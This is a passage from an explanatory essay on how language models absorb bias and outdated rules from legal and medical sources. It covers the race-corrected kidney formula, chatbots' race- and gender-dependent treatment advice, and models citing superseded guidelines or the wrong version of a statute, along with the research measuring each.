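Posner and Saran leave open whether following the law more closely made GPT-4o a better or worse judge. In the lecture, Posner leaned towards worse and asked whether anyone would want law students as judges. On this view, experienced judges have learned when a strict reading of the law would be unjust, and they depart from it out of mercy or good sense that their written reasons leave out.

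Other scholars defend such judgment on more general grounds. Nathalie Smuha argues that good judging takes human virtues as well as legal knowledge, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026). Eric Alston and William Lehr, in a paper described in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), identify three kinds of case that existing rules cannot settle. The first involves facts that no one anticipated when the law was made. In the second, the facts are clear, but the legal standard is too imprecise to show whether they meet it. In the third, the judge must weigh considerations that have no common measure.

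Their argument fits South Dakota's standard better than it fits Wyoming's rule or the war-crimes appeal. Wyoming's rule leaves a judge little to weigh. In the appeal, the defendant's character was legally irrelevant by design, and mercy usually belongs at sentencing. Leniency towards a likeable defendant also means an unlikeable one with the same case does worse.

The argument for treating the judges' departures as errors is partly about who should hold power. Frederick Schauer's *Formalism* (1988) defends rules because they stop decision-makers from acting on considerations that someone else has the authority to weigh. If a legislature caps damages, a judge who quietly awards the full amount has overridden it, even if the motive was good. The judges' written reasons in the war-crimes appeal never mentioned the defendant's character, so neither side could have challenged its influence in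 a further appeal.

The experiments cannot show which explanation is right, because they record what the judges decided and wrote but not why they departed from the law. Researchers could learn more by showing the judges their own results. A judge who had misread the choice-of-law test would presumably want to correct the mistake, while one who thought the cap unjust might stand by the award and explain why.

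The reason a judge gives for a decision also affects what a model learns from it. In the invented deposit case, an earlier court had excused a landlord who was in hospital when the list was due. The exception was merciful, but it became part of the law because the judge wrote it down, and a formalist model that read the decision could apply it to the next landlord in hospital. If the judge had given a different reason for the same mercy, the model would have learned that reason instead.

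## What do models take from guidelines, and what from patient notes?

A judge's opinion contains both a rule and a decision, but in medicine the rules are in guidelines and the decisions are in patient notes. A model may learn prejudice from the guidelines as well as from the notes. The official guidance on one kidney formula, for example, contained a racial assumption.

### The race correction in the kidney formula

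Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate, the volume of blood plasma the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly takes hours of timed blood and urine samples, so doctors usually estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that comes mostly from muscle. Creatinine builds up in the blood when the kidneys are failing, but muscular people also produce more of it, which is one reason the formulas used for the estimate adjust for age and sex.

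For two decades, the standard formulas also adjusted for race. The first to do so, in 1999, came from a study of 1,628 patients in which Black patients had more creatinine than White patients with the same measured kidney function. Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware (2023), in *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, report that the study's staff decided each patient's race themselves, probably by skin colour. The explanation they offered, that Black people have more muscle on average, relied on badly flawed studies. An improved formula followed in 2009. For anyone whose creatinine is above the level k, it is:

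estimate = 141 × (creatinine / k)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 (if female) × 1.159 (if Black)

Creatinine is in milligrams per decilitre, and k is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men. The last number is the race correction, which raises a Black patient's estimate by 15.9%.

Suppose a 50-year-old woman in the United States has a creatinine level of 2.9. She can qualify for the kidney transplant waiting list once her estimated kidney function (eGFR) falls to 20. The last row of this table uses the 2021 race-free formula from *eGFR Equations for Adults*, a page by NIDDK, the US government's kidney research institute.

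| Formula | Her estimate | Does she qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, if her doctor records her as Black | 21.0 | No |
| 2009, if her doctor does not | 18.1 | Yes |
| 2021, without race | 19.1 | Yes |

With the race correction, she would have to wait until her creatinine reached about 3.0. Without it, she would have qualified at 2.7.

KDIGO, an international body that writes kidney guidelines, recommended that laboratories report results from the 2009 formula, according to *The Glomerular Filtration Rate*. A laboratory that followed this advice exactly would give two women with identical blood tests different results because of their race.

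### Why kidney specialists dropped the correction

The correction was based on evidence. In the data used for the 2009 formula, Black participants' measured kidney function was on average 15.9% higher than that of other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex. But Mohottige and colleagues point out that the formula performed poorly in South Africa and Ghana, and that the correction made it substantially overestimate kidney function in two groups of people of African ancestry in Europe. The cause of the higher creatinine in the American studies, perhaps diet, does not seem to be a trait of Black people in general.

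The correction also delayed access to transplants. In *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021) used data on 1,658 Black Americans with kidney disease. Without the correction, the median time from enrolment to the transplant threshold would have been 12.0 years instead of 13.9.

Zelnick and colleagues also compared the estimates with direct measurements in 311 of these patients. Whether the correction made the estimate more accurate depended on how ill the patient was. For measured values between 20 and 25, just above the threshold, the estimate was 5.1 units too high with the correction and 1.3 too high without it. For values between 40 and 45, it was almost exact with the correction and 5.9 too low without it.

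In September 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new formula for estimating kidney function that leaves out race, after considering 26 approaches. It also recommended wider use of cystatin C, another substance in the blood that doctors can use for the estimate. Researchers still disagree about how much the change reduced accuracy, according to *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*.

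*CYSTATIN C* explains that the new formula tends to underestimate kidney function in Black patients and slightly overestimate it in others. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, objects that 5.51 million White and other non-Black adults would no longer count as having chronic kidney disease. Europe's federation of clinical laboratories kept the 2009 formula without its adjustment for Black patients. The recommended formula therefore depends on where a patient lives, and a chatbot needs that information to name it.

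Much of the disagreement is about which error does more harm. An estimate of kidney function that is too high can delay a transplant, while one that is too low can lead a doctor to prescribe too little of a cancer drug or withhold the diabetes drug metformin. Black Americans develop kidney failure at two to four times the rate of White Americans, so delays in referral were especially serious for them.

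### Repairing the waiting lists

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the US transplant system, prohibited race-based formulas on 27 July 2022 (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, 2024). In January 2023 it began to backdate the waiting times of Black patients whom the old formula had held back (UNOS, *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*). Hospitals had to search old medical records for test results that would have qualified a patient sooner.

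By June 2025, 21,119 patients had received extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years, according to HealthDay (2026). The transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, then declined slowly. The rate among other patients had a similar slow decline but no significant increase when the policy began, so the policy is the most likely cause of the rise among Black candidates.

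Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any credit, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). Some had no early test results because nobody diagnosed their disease until their kidneys failed. Some hospitals may also have lacked the staff to search old records from other health systems. Hospitals needed patients' records to repair the harm that the guidance had caused.

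### Nine questions about race

In 2023, physicians and researchers tested whether chatbots repeated the kidney correction and other race-based claims. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions, five times each. Two physicians checked every response, and a third settled disagreements. All four models gave some race-based answers.

The two OpenAI models sometimes included race in the kidney calculation even when the question did not mention it. Some responses justified this with the old claim about muscle. For lung capacity, race-based answers appeared only when the question was about a Black man or woman. GPT-4, for example, gave normal values 10% to 15% lower for Black people.

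The kidney result is unusually good evidence that a model learned something from official guidance. The 2009 formula has a race term, so writing it out in full means including race, whoever the patient is. OpenAI said most of GPT-4's pretraining data ended in September 2021, the same month the task force published its recommendation, so GPT-4 had little chance to learn the new formula. The evidence is not perfect, since the models also made up some of the equations they gave.

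Other errors cannot have come from guidelines. All four models described differences in skin thickness between Black and White people that do not exist. No guideline contains this claim, but earlier research had found similar false beliefs among medical students and junior doctors. Yet all four models rejected the idea that White people have larger brains. Post-training may explain why they rejected one false claim and repeated the other, because raters are more likely to recognise and mark down a notorious racist claim than an obscure one.

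No one seems to have published a repeat of the nine questions on the leading models of 2026. These models have had five more years of text about the new kidney formula to learn from, so I expect them to use it in most answers. I am less sure how they would do on skin thickness, because no medical society ever had to announce a change.

### Notes with the patient's race removed

Patient notes can reveal a patient's race without stating it. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) collected nurses' notes on about 58,000 Black and White patients at two hospitals, in Boston and New York. They deleted words that named a patient's race, such as "Caucasian", and trained models to predict it from the remaining text. The best model reached an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. An AUC of 0.83 means that, for a randomly chosen Black patient and White patient, the model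 gives the Black patient the higher probability of being Black 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Some of the clues were medical. Sickle cell disease and asthma are more common among Black Americans, so they appear more often in Black patients' notes. Other clues came from what nurses noticed or chose to write. "Pale", "reddened" and "bruising" were associated with White patients, although nurses should look for these signs in everyone and may be missing them on darker skin. Among married women in Boston, a husband appeared in the notes of 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients. Deleting the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered the Boston AUC only to 0.73.

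Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess the race of ten patients from their notes. The physicians were right 54% of the time and described about three quarters of their answers as complete guesses. The researchers took the 54% as evidence that people cannot detect the information about race that the model uses, but the physicians' descriptions of their answers are better evidence. The researchers had picked four notes that the model classified correctly, four that it got wrong and two that it was unsure about, so the model would have done about as badly on the same ten.

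To test whether these clues could affect treatment, Adam and colleagues ran a simulation with real notes and an invented treatment. They took 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults and randomly assigned half of them a condition that called for the treatment. They then withheld it from Black patients more often than from White ones, and trained a simple model to predict who had received it. The model's inputs included the condition and the notes, but not the patients' race. When Black patients in the training data were treated 30 percentage points less often, the model recommended the treatment for them nearly 10 points less often. With a 10-point gap in the training data, the gap in the model's recommendations was 3 points.

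A single word can show how this happens. Suppose half the patients are White and half are Black, all of them need a treatment, and doctors give it to 80% of the White patients and 50% of the Black patients. The word "pale" appears in the notes of 30% of the White patients and 10% of the Black patients. Three quarters of the patients with "pale" in their notes are then White, so 72.5% of them got the treatment, compared with 63% of the rest. A model given only this word will predict treatment more often when it appears. Its average prediction is 65.9% for White patients and 64.1% for Black patients, even though paleness had no effect on any doctor's decision. The word alone reproduces about 2 points of the 30-point gap in treatment, and further clues can add to that.

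The simulation shows how a model could copy biased treatment, but it doesn't measure how biased treatment is in real notes. It also used logistic regression on word counts, a much simpler method than a language model. A modern language model reading whole notes could probably infer race more accurately and would then copy more of the treatment gap. This matters mainly for hospitals that train models on their own records, because general models probably see few patient notes.

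Whether clues to race help a model depends largely on what the developer trains it to predict. If the target were a guideline that says to treat everyone with the condition, "pale" would no longer help the prediction. But if the target were the kidney estimate under the 2009 formula, clues to race would be useful again, because the guidance itself gave Black patients a different number.

### Heart attacks and unstable angina

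General chatbots also give different advice depending on a patient's race or gender. *ChatGPT Exhibits Gender and Racial Biases in Acute Coronary Syndrome Management* (Zhang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, now long out of date, with three descriptions of a 65-year-old with chest pain. Two described heart attacks: a STEMI, which produces a distinctive change on the heart tracing, and an NSTEMI, which produces subtler changes. The third described unstable angina, with three days of pain at rest but a normal tracing and blood test. The researchers added a race, a gender or neither, and asked each treatment question 200 times.

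For both kinds of heart attack, the chatbot always recommended either angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, or a stress test. For unstable angina, its advice depended heavily on who the patient was. Its advice on a high dose of a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, followed a different pattern:

| Patient described as | Angiography or stress test, unstable angina | High-dose statin, STEMI | High-dose statin, unstable angina |
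|---|---|---|---|
| No race or gender given | 83% | 46.5% | 57% |
| White | 86.5% | 55% | 48% |
| Black | 37.5% | 27.5% | 53.5% |
| Hispanic | 67.5% | 21.5% | 23.5% |
| Male | 95.5% | 59% | 67.5% |
| Female | 60.5% | 26% | 34% |

Zhang and colleagues note that unstable angina has fewer explicit guidelines, and conclude that bias grows when a model has to use more judgment. If they are right, a clear guideline limits bias by leaving less room for the patient's identity to influence the model.

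The angiography results do not establish this, because the chatbot already recommended angiography 100% of the time for heart attacks. In unstable angina, describing the patient as Black instead of White divided the odds of a recommendation by about 11. Suppose a White patient with a STEMI had a 99.97% chance of a recommendation. Dividing those odds by 11 would leave a 99.7% chance, and 200 answers would probably contain at most one refusal. So the bias could be just as strong for heart attacks and not appear in the results.

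Statins are a better test of bias because the chatbot recommended a high dose well under 100% of the time for a STEMI. White patients with a STEMI were recommended the high dose 27.5 percentage points more often than Black patients, while for unstable angina Black patients were recommended it slightly more often. The gap between men and women was almost the same for both conditions. Zhang and colleagues count a high dose as the guideline treatment, so the guideline did not prevent these gaps. For an NSTEMI, the chatbot recommended the high dose at least 93.5% of the time for every group, and rates that high may again have hidden a bias.

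All these figures also depend on a single description of each condition. Asking the same question 200 times shows how consistent the chatbot is, but a description of another patient with unstable angina might have produced a different pattern of answers.

The source of the bias is uncertain too. Zhang and colleagues note that women and minority patients do receive less of this care, so the chatbot may have learned from descriptions of real practice. It could have done so without reading any patient notes, because medical journals contain many papers reporting that doctors undertreat women with heart disease. A model trained to predict the next word could learn to associate women with less treatment even from papers that criticise the undertreatment.

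Asking the chatbot to explain its reasoning before it answered had mixed results. For unstable angina, it now recommended angiography or a stress test for 67.5% of women and 66.5% of men, but the gender gap closed mainly because the figure for men had fallen by 29 points. The chatbot more often suggested that the patient consult a specialist. The figure for Black patients rose from 37.5% to 61%, still 17 points below that for White patients. Writing reasons first also reduced bias among the Chinese judges in Liu's experiment.

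### The same test on newer models

Newer models still respond to a patient's background. In *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025) tested six leading models of late 2025 on two epilepsy cases. The patient in the first case was either a male banker from Texas or an undocumented woman from Mexico with dirty clothes and a bad smell, and the seizures and test results were identical in both versions. The models diagnosed epilepsy in 58% of answers about the banker and 13% of answers about the woman. In the second case, they correctly recommended a change of medication in 63% of answers about a rich man and 38% of answers about a poor woman.

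The researchers took the correct answers from published guidelines, so this is further evidence that a guideline helps only if the model has learned it and applies it. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the right treatment in all 20 answers, so it showed no gap between the two patients. It also showed no gap in the diagnosis case, but only because all 20 answers were wrong.

The size of the gaps is hard to interpret because sex, nationality, job and clothing all changed at once. Sex is also somewhat relevant to the diagnosis, since doctors diagnose seizures with a psychological cause more often in women. Still, it is hard to think of a medical reason for a 45-point difference. Bhansali and colleagues also cite a larger body of work, including a 2025 paper by Omar and colleagues, in which models recommended advanced care less often for low-income patients when the clinical details were the same.

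Bhansali and colleagues then added a sentence asking the models to ignore irrelevant facts. The average gap fell from 45 to 27 points for diagnosis and from 25 to 8 for treatment. With this sentence, Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed both patients correctly every time. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from diagnosing the woman correctly in 3 of 10 answers to getting all 10 wrong.

A stronger test of whether guidelines restrain bias would use cases in which a model recommends treatment about half the time, so a gap could appear in either direction. Researchers would include the relevant guideline in half of the prompts and vary the patient's identity in all of them. If the gaps shrank only in prompts with the guideline, that would support Zhang and colleagues' explanation. Researchers could also include the 2009 kidney guidance, which ought to widen the gap between Black and White patients.

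### Stereotypes in invented patients

Teachers can use language models to write practice cases for medical students, but the patients in those cases may be stereotypes. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two early-2025 models designed to reason before they answer, write short cases about US patients. Each model wrote 1,000 cases for each of 18 conditions, 36,000 in total, and the researchers compared the patients with published US figures.

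Black patients were overrepresented by a median of 44 percentage points in o3-mini's cases and 31 points in DeepSeek-R1's, compared with 15 points for GPT-4 in an earlier study. The share of at least one racial group was off by more than 20 points in 14 of the 18 conditions for o3-mini, 16 for DeepSeek-R1 and 12 for GPT-4. The models also overrepresented whichever sex a condition affects more often. The comparison with GPT-4 is imperfect because the earlier study used somewhat different prompts, but there is no sign that reasoning reduced these errors.

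It may have made things worse. Docking and colleagues read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for 20 cases and found that it chose patients with phrases such as "more prevalent in", without using any figures. But a group's higher risk doesn't by itself show what share of patients belong to that group. Suppose a disease is three times as common among Black Americans, who are about 13% of the population, as among everyone else. Black patients would make up 31% of all patients. A model that always picks the group at highest risk would make every patient Black, overstating their share by 69 percentage points even though it was right about the risk.

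This does not necessarily mean the model is prejudiced. If a teacher asks for one typical case, it is reasonable to choose a patient from a group at higher risk, and the error appears only across 1,000 cases. But students who have only seen Black patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, may be slow to recognise it in anyone else. A teacher could avoid some of this by asking for 100 patients at once and giving the model the real proportions. Docking and colleagues did not test whether the same stereotypes affect a model's advice about treatment.

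Real differences between groups also make it harder to judge models' advice. A patient's background can be a legitimate clue before the diagnosis is clear. For example, women with chest pain are less likely than men of the same age to have blocked arteries, so a small gap in angiography for unstable angina might be defensible. Once tests have shown a heart attack, a gap in treatment can't be defended this way, because it no longer matters how common heart attacks are in the patient's group. GPT-3.5's advice on statins for a STEMI is therefore clearer evidence of bias than its advice on angiography for unstable angina, even though the gap between Black and White patients was larger for angiography.

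## What happens when the law or the guideline changes?

When the kidney task force recommended a formula for kidney function that leaves out race in 2021, existing textbooks, journal articles and web pages still contained the old formula. A model trained afterwards learns from both, often with more text on the old one. The same happens when a court opinion is overruled.

### Why the old rule can outnumber the new one

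Suppose a medical society changes its first-choice treatment from drug A to drug B in 2023. A model's training data contains 700 passages from before the change, all recommending A, and 500 from after it. Of the later passages, 300 recommend B, but 200 still recommend A because their writers copied older pages. If the model ignores dates, it minimizes its loss by giving A a probability of 75%, since 900 of the 1,200 passages recommend it. If it uses the dates, its probability for A in recent text falls to 40%, so it could still recommend A to a patient who should be taking B.

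*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) points out an extra problem with statutes, which is that an amending act usually states only the new wording. In the invented state where landlords have 30 days to send a list of deductions, an amendment might read "in section 12, replace '30' with '21'". It doesn't mention landlords or deposits, while hundreds of advice pages for tenants still explain the 30-day deadline in full. A search for "deposit deadline" would find the advice pages and miss the amendment.

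Court archives contain a great deal of superseded law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) compared 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts with the statutes in force on 1 September 2026. About half of the decisions, and 67% of those from the Supreme Court, cited at least one provision that the legislature had since amended or repealed. Some of these changes don't matter, though. Among 759 test questions that involved amended provisions, the amendment changed the rule in 428 and only the wording in 331.

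### Cochrane reviews that changed their verdict

The European Association of Urology's 2024 guideline recommended that doctors consider the drug sacituzumab govitecan for urothelial cancer, which usually starts in the bladder. The 2025 edition dropped the recommendation after the drug lost its US approval for that cancer, according to *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026). A chatbot that still suggests the drug could delay a patient from getting a better treatment or joining a clinical trial.

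In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) tested how often models give such outdated answers. They used reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that pools the studies on a medical question and updates many of its reviews as evidence comes in. They turned each review into a question with one of three verdicts: supported, refuted, or not enough information. The verdict had changed for 512 questions, which make up a dataset called MedChangeQA. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence on whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children, and a 2019 update found that they may.

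Eight models answered from memory and gave the outdated verdict in 32% to 41% of cases. Random guessing among the three verdicts would give it 33% of the time. A model's general caution also affects the figure. The old verdict was "not enough information" for 237 of the 512 questions, so a model that always gave this answer would give the outdated verdict in 46% of cases without having memorised any old reviews.

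The models' F1 scores don't show a clear pattern either. Six of the eight models scored higher against the old verdicts than the new ones, by up to 4.8 points, but Llama 3.3 scored 7.4 points higher against the new ones and OLMo 2 scored 2.9 points higher. All the scores were low, between 26 and 36 out of 100.

Vladika and colleagues also searched Dolma, an open corpus that they treat as OLMo 2's training data, for the title of every review. Older reviews appeared more often, which fits the idea that old findings have had longer to spread. However, OLMo 2 was one of the two models that did better on the new verdicts, so title counts did not predict its answers. The full set of 16,501 questions supports the idea more strongly. The models' average score was lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before, although their training data ran to 2023.

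A Cochrane review reports what the studies show, and a guideline panel then decides what doctors should do. The 2019 antibiotics review still warned that the benefit might be small and that resistance was a risk, so a doctor could reasonably have made the same choice before and after it.

### Successive editions of a guideline

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests models with TempoMed-Bench, a set of 721 multiple-choice questions about cases where an organisation revised its own guideline on a topic. The options are the current recommendation, the old one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

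GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the old one 15.1%. It chose the two wrong answers a combined 2.9% of the time, so most of its errors look like outdated knowledge rather than guesswork. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, chose the old advice 25.3% of the time and a wrong answer 14.0%. These results are better evidence of outdated knowledge than those from MedChangeQA, although real advice from an old guideline may simply be more plausible than advice the question writers made up.

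Accuracy fell steadily as guidelines got newer, with no sudden drop at the date when a model's training data ended. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in the training data because fewer people have cited them. If so, a guideline published a year before that date would appear in the data, but rarely.

When asked what an earlier edition had recommended, the models were between a quarter and just over half as accurate as they were on current advice. Guan and colleagues also gave models an old and a new recommendation and asked, for each year from 2000 to 2026, whether the latest guideline at that time supported each one. Correct answers would switch from the old recommendation to the new one in the year of the update. GPT-5's answers did this in about 4% of cases, and in 78% they followed no coherent pattern from year to year.

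A researcher reading old patient notes, or a court deciding whether a doctor was negligent in 2015, needs to know what advice doctors had at the time.

### Reading a decision that overrules another

Most of these medical errors involve memory, but models can also miss a change when the document that makes it is in front of them. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave five models the full text of US Supreme Court opinions that expressly overruled an earlier decision, and asked which decision it was. The dataset has 236 such pairs. These are the results for the two best models:

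| Year of the overruling decision | Number of pairs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1810–1881 | 17 | 65% | 35% |
| 1882–1953 | 65 | 72% | 54% |
| 1954–2025 | 154 | 75% | 82% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower scores on older cases to training on mostly modern legal text. That seems likely for GPT-5, though the earliest period has only 17 pairs, of which GPT-5 got 6 right (35%). Gemini's scores hardly changed between the two later periods. Old opinions also cite cases in unfamiliar ways and may be harder for anyone to follow. Some errors were partial, because an answer counted as correct only if it named every case the opinion overruled.

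The researchers then named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier, which was true of every pair. GPT-5 answered no in 55 of the 236 pairs, and Gemini answered "unknown" in 131. When the researchers reversed the question, asking whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, both models correctly answered no every time. But a model that always answered no would also have scored 100% on the reversed question, so this is weak evidence that the models took the order of events into account.

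These tests measure reading, so they don't show how often a model relies on an overruled case from memory. They also leave out precedents that no court has formally overruled, including many of the slave cases, because there is no overruling opinion to read.

### New law applied to old events

The most recent version of a statute can be the wrong one to apply, because courts generally use the law in force when the relevant events happened, even if the legislature has since changed it. If the 21-day deadline took effect in March, a landlord whose tenant left in January would normally still have 30 days.

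China replaced several of its civil statutes with a single Civil Code in January 2021, which makes it a good place to test this. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half decided under the old statutes and half under the Code. They gave nine models the facts and the plaintiff's claims from samples of these cases and asked which provisions applied. The score for a case was:

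score = provisions that the model and the court both chose, in the same version / all provisions that either chose

All nine models scored above 0.70 when the new law applied and below 0.25 when the old law did. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors came from citing the Code where an earlier statute governed, and at most 14% came from citing an earlier statute where the Code governed.

The models did much better on separate questions about the law itself. When shown a provision and asked whether it came from the Code or the earlier statute, they were right 88% to 100% of the time. All also scored above 80% on questions about when the Code applies to earlier events. A short reminder to consider when the events took place and whether the law was retroactive raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 0.14 to about 0.5, although the reminder contained no rule for choosing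 a version. Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from about 0.02 to about 0.1.

Half of the test cases were deliberately chosen to fall under the old law, but a user who asks about something that happened last month is better off with a model that assumes the new law applies. The reference answers are also based on what each court cited, and Chinese law lets the Code govern some earlier events, so a few of the answers marked wrong may be defensible.

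The two-option questions also don't prove that models know a statute's history well, because recognising an old provision is easier than remembering when it applied. In *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), models had to name the version of a Chinese statute that was in force on a given date, without a list to choose from. The best score was 61%.

Models make both kinds of error on German law. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, had a model write questions about amended statutes, and legal experts accepted 312 of them. In one, a police officer orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver in March 2017, although a judge is available to authorise it. This was unlawful at the time, but an amendment that August let police order such tests themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 got the outcome right on 35% of these single-provision questions when answering from memory.

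Other questions depended on amendments made after a model's training data ended, such as a January 2025 rule that lets German tenants object to an eviction by email. GPT-5.1 reached the right outcome in 40% of them, but many had only two possible answers, which made a correct guess more likely. None of its answers had fully correct reasoning.

### Why the errors run in opposite directions

Some of the contrast between medicine and law comes from the questions that researchers ask. Vladika and colleagues wanted the latest verdict, so models could get the date wrong only by giving an old one. In the Chinese cases governed by old law, they could get it wrong only by applying the new law. But the Chinese test also included cases under the new law, and models seldom applied the old statutes to those, so their bias toward new law seems real.

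The amount of text may explain that preference. The Civil Code had been in force for about five years when Huang and colleagues tested their models, long enough for many judgments, textbooks and news stories about it to appear online. A revised guideline on one disease attracts much less attention. If so, models favour whichever version people have written about more, whether that is the old guideline or the new code. Post-training could strengthen the preference for new law, since raters presumably like up-to-date answers. Huang and colleagues did not inspect any training data, so both explanations are guesses.

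What the two errors have in common becomes clearer if we separate knowing a rule from choosing it:

P(answer) = sum over versions of P(model picks that version) × P(answer, given that version)

Suppose a model knows the old and new versions of a statute perfectly but picks the new one 80% of the time, whatever the date of the events. It will be right in 80% of cases under the new law and 20% under the old, close to the pattern in the Chinese results. More legal knowledge would not help this model. It needs to work out which date matters and use it to choose the version. The gain from a short reminder suggests that models can often do this but don't by default.

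The guideline errors probably also come from gaps in the model's knowledge. If a model has barely learned the new recommendation, telling it to check the date won't teach it what the recommendation says.

### Retrieval that takes account of dates

The obvious remedy is to give the model the right text with the question. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre tried this with French tax law in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026). The numbers in French tax law change often. The standard corporate tax rate, for instance, was 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019 and 25% from 2022. Their database holds 32,436 versions of tax provisions, each with start and end dates, and their search tool returns the version that applied on the date in the question.

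Eleven models averaged 2.7% on 209 questions when they had only the current text, and 98.3% with the dated search. The first score was low largely because the researchers kept only questions that the models couldn't answer from memory and, with one exception, whose answers weren't in the current text. The second score is more informative because it shows that models can nearly always pick out the right number once they have the right version. However, every question gave a clear date, and 84% also gave the number of the provision, which few taxpayers would know.

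Prior and colleagues compared ordinary web search with a system that searches statutes by date. The system extracted a date from the question, then let the model choose provisions from a statute's table of contents, limited to the versions in force on that date.

| Which law the question needs | Model | From memory | Web search | Dated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amended after training | GPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% |
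| Amended after training | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 83% |
| Older version | GPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Older version | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 81% |
| Older version | DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 40% | 44% |

The percentages are for answers with a fully correct outcome, and the older-version rows cover questions about a single provision. The memory scores may be too low, because the prompt told models to rely only on the legal texts provided, although none were, and to decline if they lacked information. Claude Opus 4.5 declined 25 of the 113 older-version questions. Web search worked better for events after October 2014 than for earlier ones, probably because search engines favour recent pages. The researchers found no significant difference between the two periods when models had no web search, and they call their evidence of a bias towards recent law mixed.

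Developers can train a model to include dates in its searches. In *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026), a legal search agent trained by reinforcement learning used dates in 502 of its queries on one set of questions, while other agents built on the same model did so at most 227 times. Its answers also became more consistent with the law in force at the time.

A date filter finds the right version of a law only if it is given the right date, and choosing that date can be the hard part. Suppose someone guaranteed a loan in 2016, the borrower stopped paying in 2022, and the case reached court in 2023. Before searching, a lawyer has to decide which of these events legally determines the version that applies.

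The gains are also smaller on ordinary court cases. Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models on questions from real Thai decisions and graded their answers on a 10-point scale. Giving a model the law as it stood at the time, instead of the current text, raised its score by an average of 0.25 points where the legislature had amended the provision and 0.79 where it had repealed it. When the models had to search for the law themselves, the gains were 0.11 and 0.47. Even with exactly the provisions the court had used, no model averaged more than 5.8, so applying the law to the facts was harder for the models than finding the right version.

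Search tools had mixed effects on accuracy in medicine. In Guan and colleagues' experiment, one tool raised GPT-5's accuracy on current guidelines from 79.7% to 85.3%, and another lowered it to 76.6%. The 79.7% starting figure was higher than in their main test. On historical guidelines, the better tool raised accuracy from 37.7% to 51.9%. In one failure, the model retrieved the right guideline but also web pages that contradicted it.

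### When the model has the new text and still gets it wrong

A model may repeat the old wording even when it is given the new text. In tests for *BLT* (2023), researchers pasted an altered section of the US Code into the prompt and asked the model to quote part of it. Claude 2.1 returned the original wording in 17 of 1,000 attempts, presumably from memory.

Current models make subtler mistakes. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions, each time giving them the old recommendation and evidence from the guideline that revised it. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of its answers, and 91.6% were clinically correct, but only 77.9% included the whole revision. The incomplete answers might leave out a condition on who should get the treatment, or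 present a weak recommendation as a strong one.

Most of the incomplete answers from GPT-5.6 Sol must have been clinically acceptable, given its 91.6%. Two physicians checked 300 answers from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and judged 144 incomplete, of which 61 were also clinically wrong. Telling this model to prioritize the new guideline reduced the share of answers that kept outdated advice from 5.9% to 4.3%, but had no clear effect on how many were complete. GPT-5 extracted the revisions and graded most of the answers, so the benchmark may contain some of its errors, although the physicians found a similar gap.

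### Training on dated text

Another approach is to put dates into the training data. Prior and colleagues describe two earlier projects on legal text. ChronosLex trained models on documents in chronological order, with measures to limit forgetting, which improved their performance on later documents. LexTempus left the main model unchanged and added small modules as the language of the law shifted, so that a question about an old case could go to a module trained on that period.

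A developer could also put the date at the top of every document. In the two-drug example, the model could then learn that A was the standard advice before 2023. But the 200 later passages that still recommend A would remain, and their dates would show only when someone wrote them, not whether the advice was still valid. Someone would have to add a second label, such as "replaced in 2023". Even then, the training data would not include changes made after training ended, so the model would still need a search tool for current questions.

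### Point-in-time databases and their gaps

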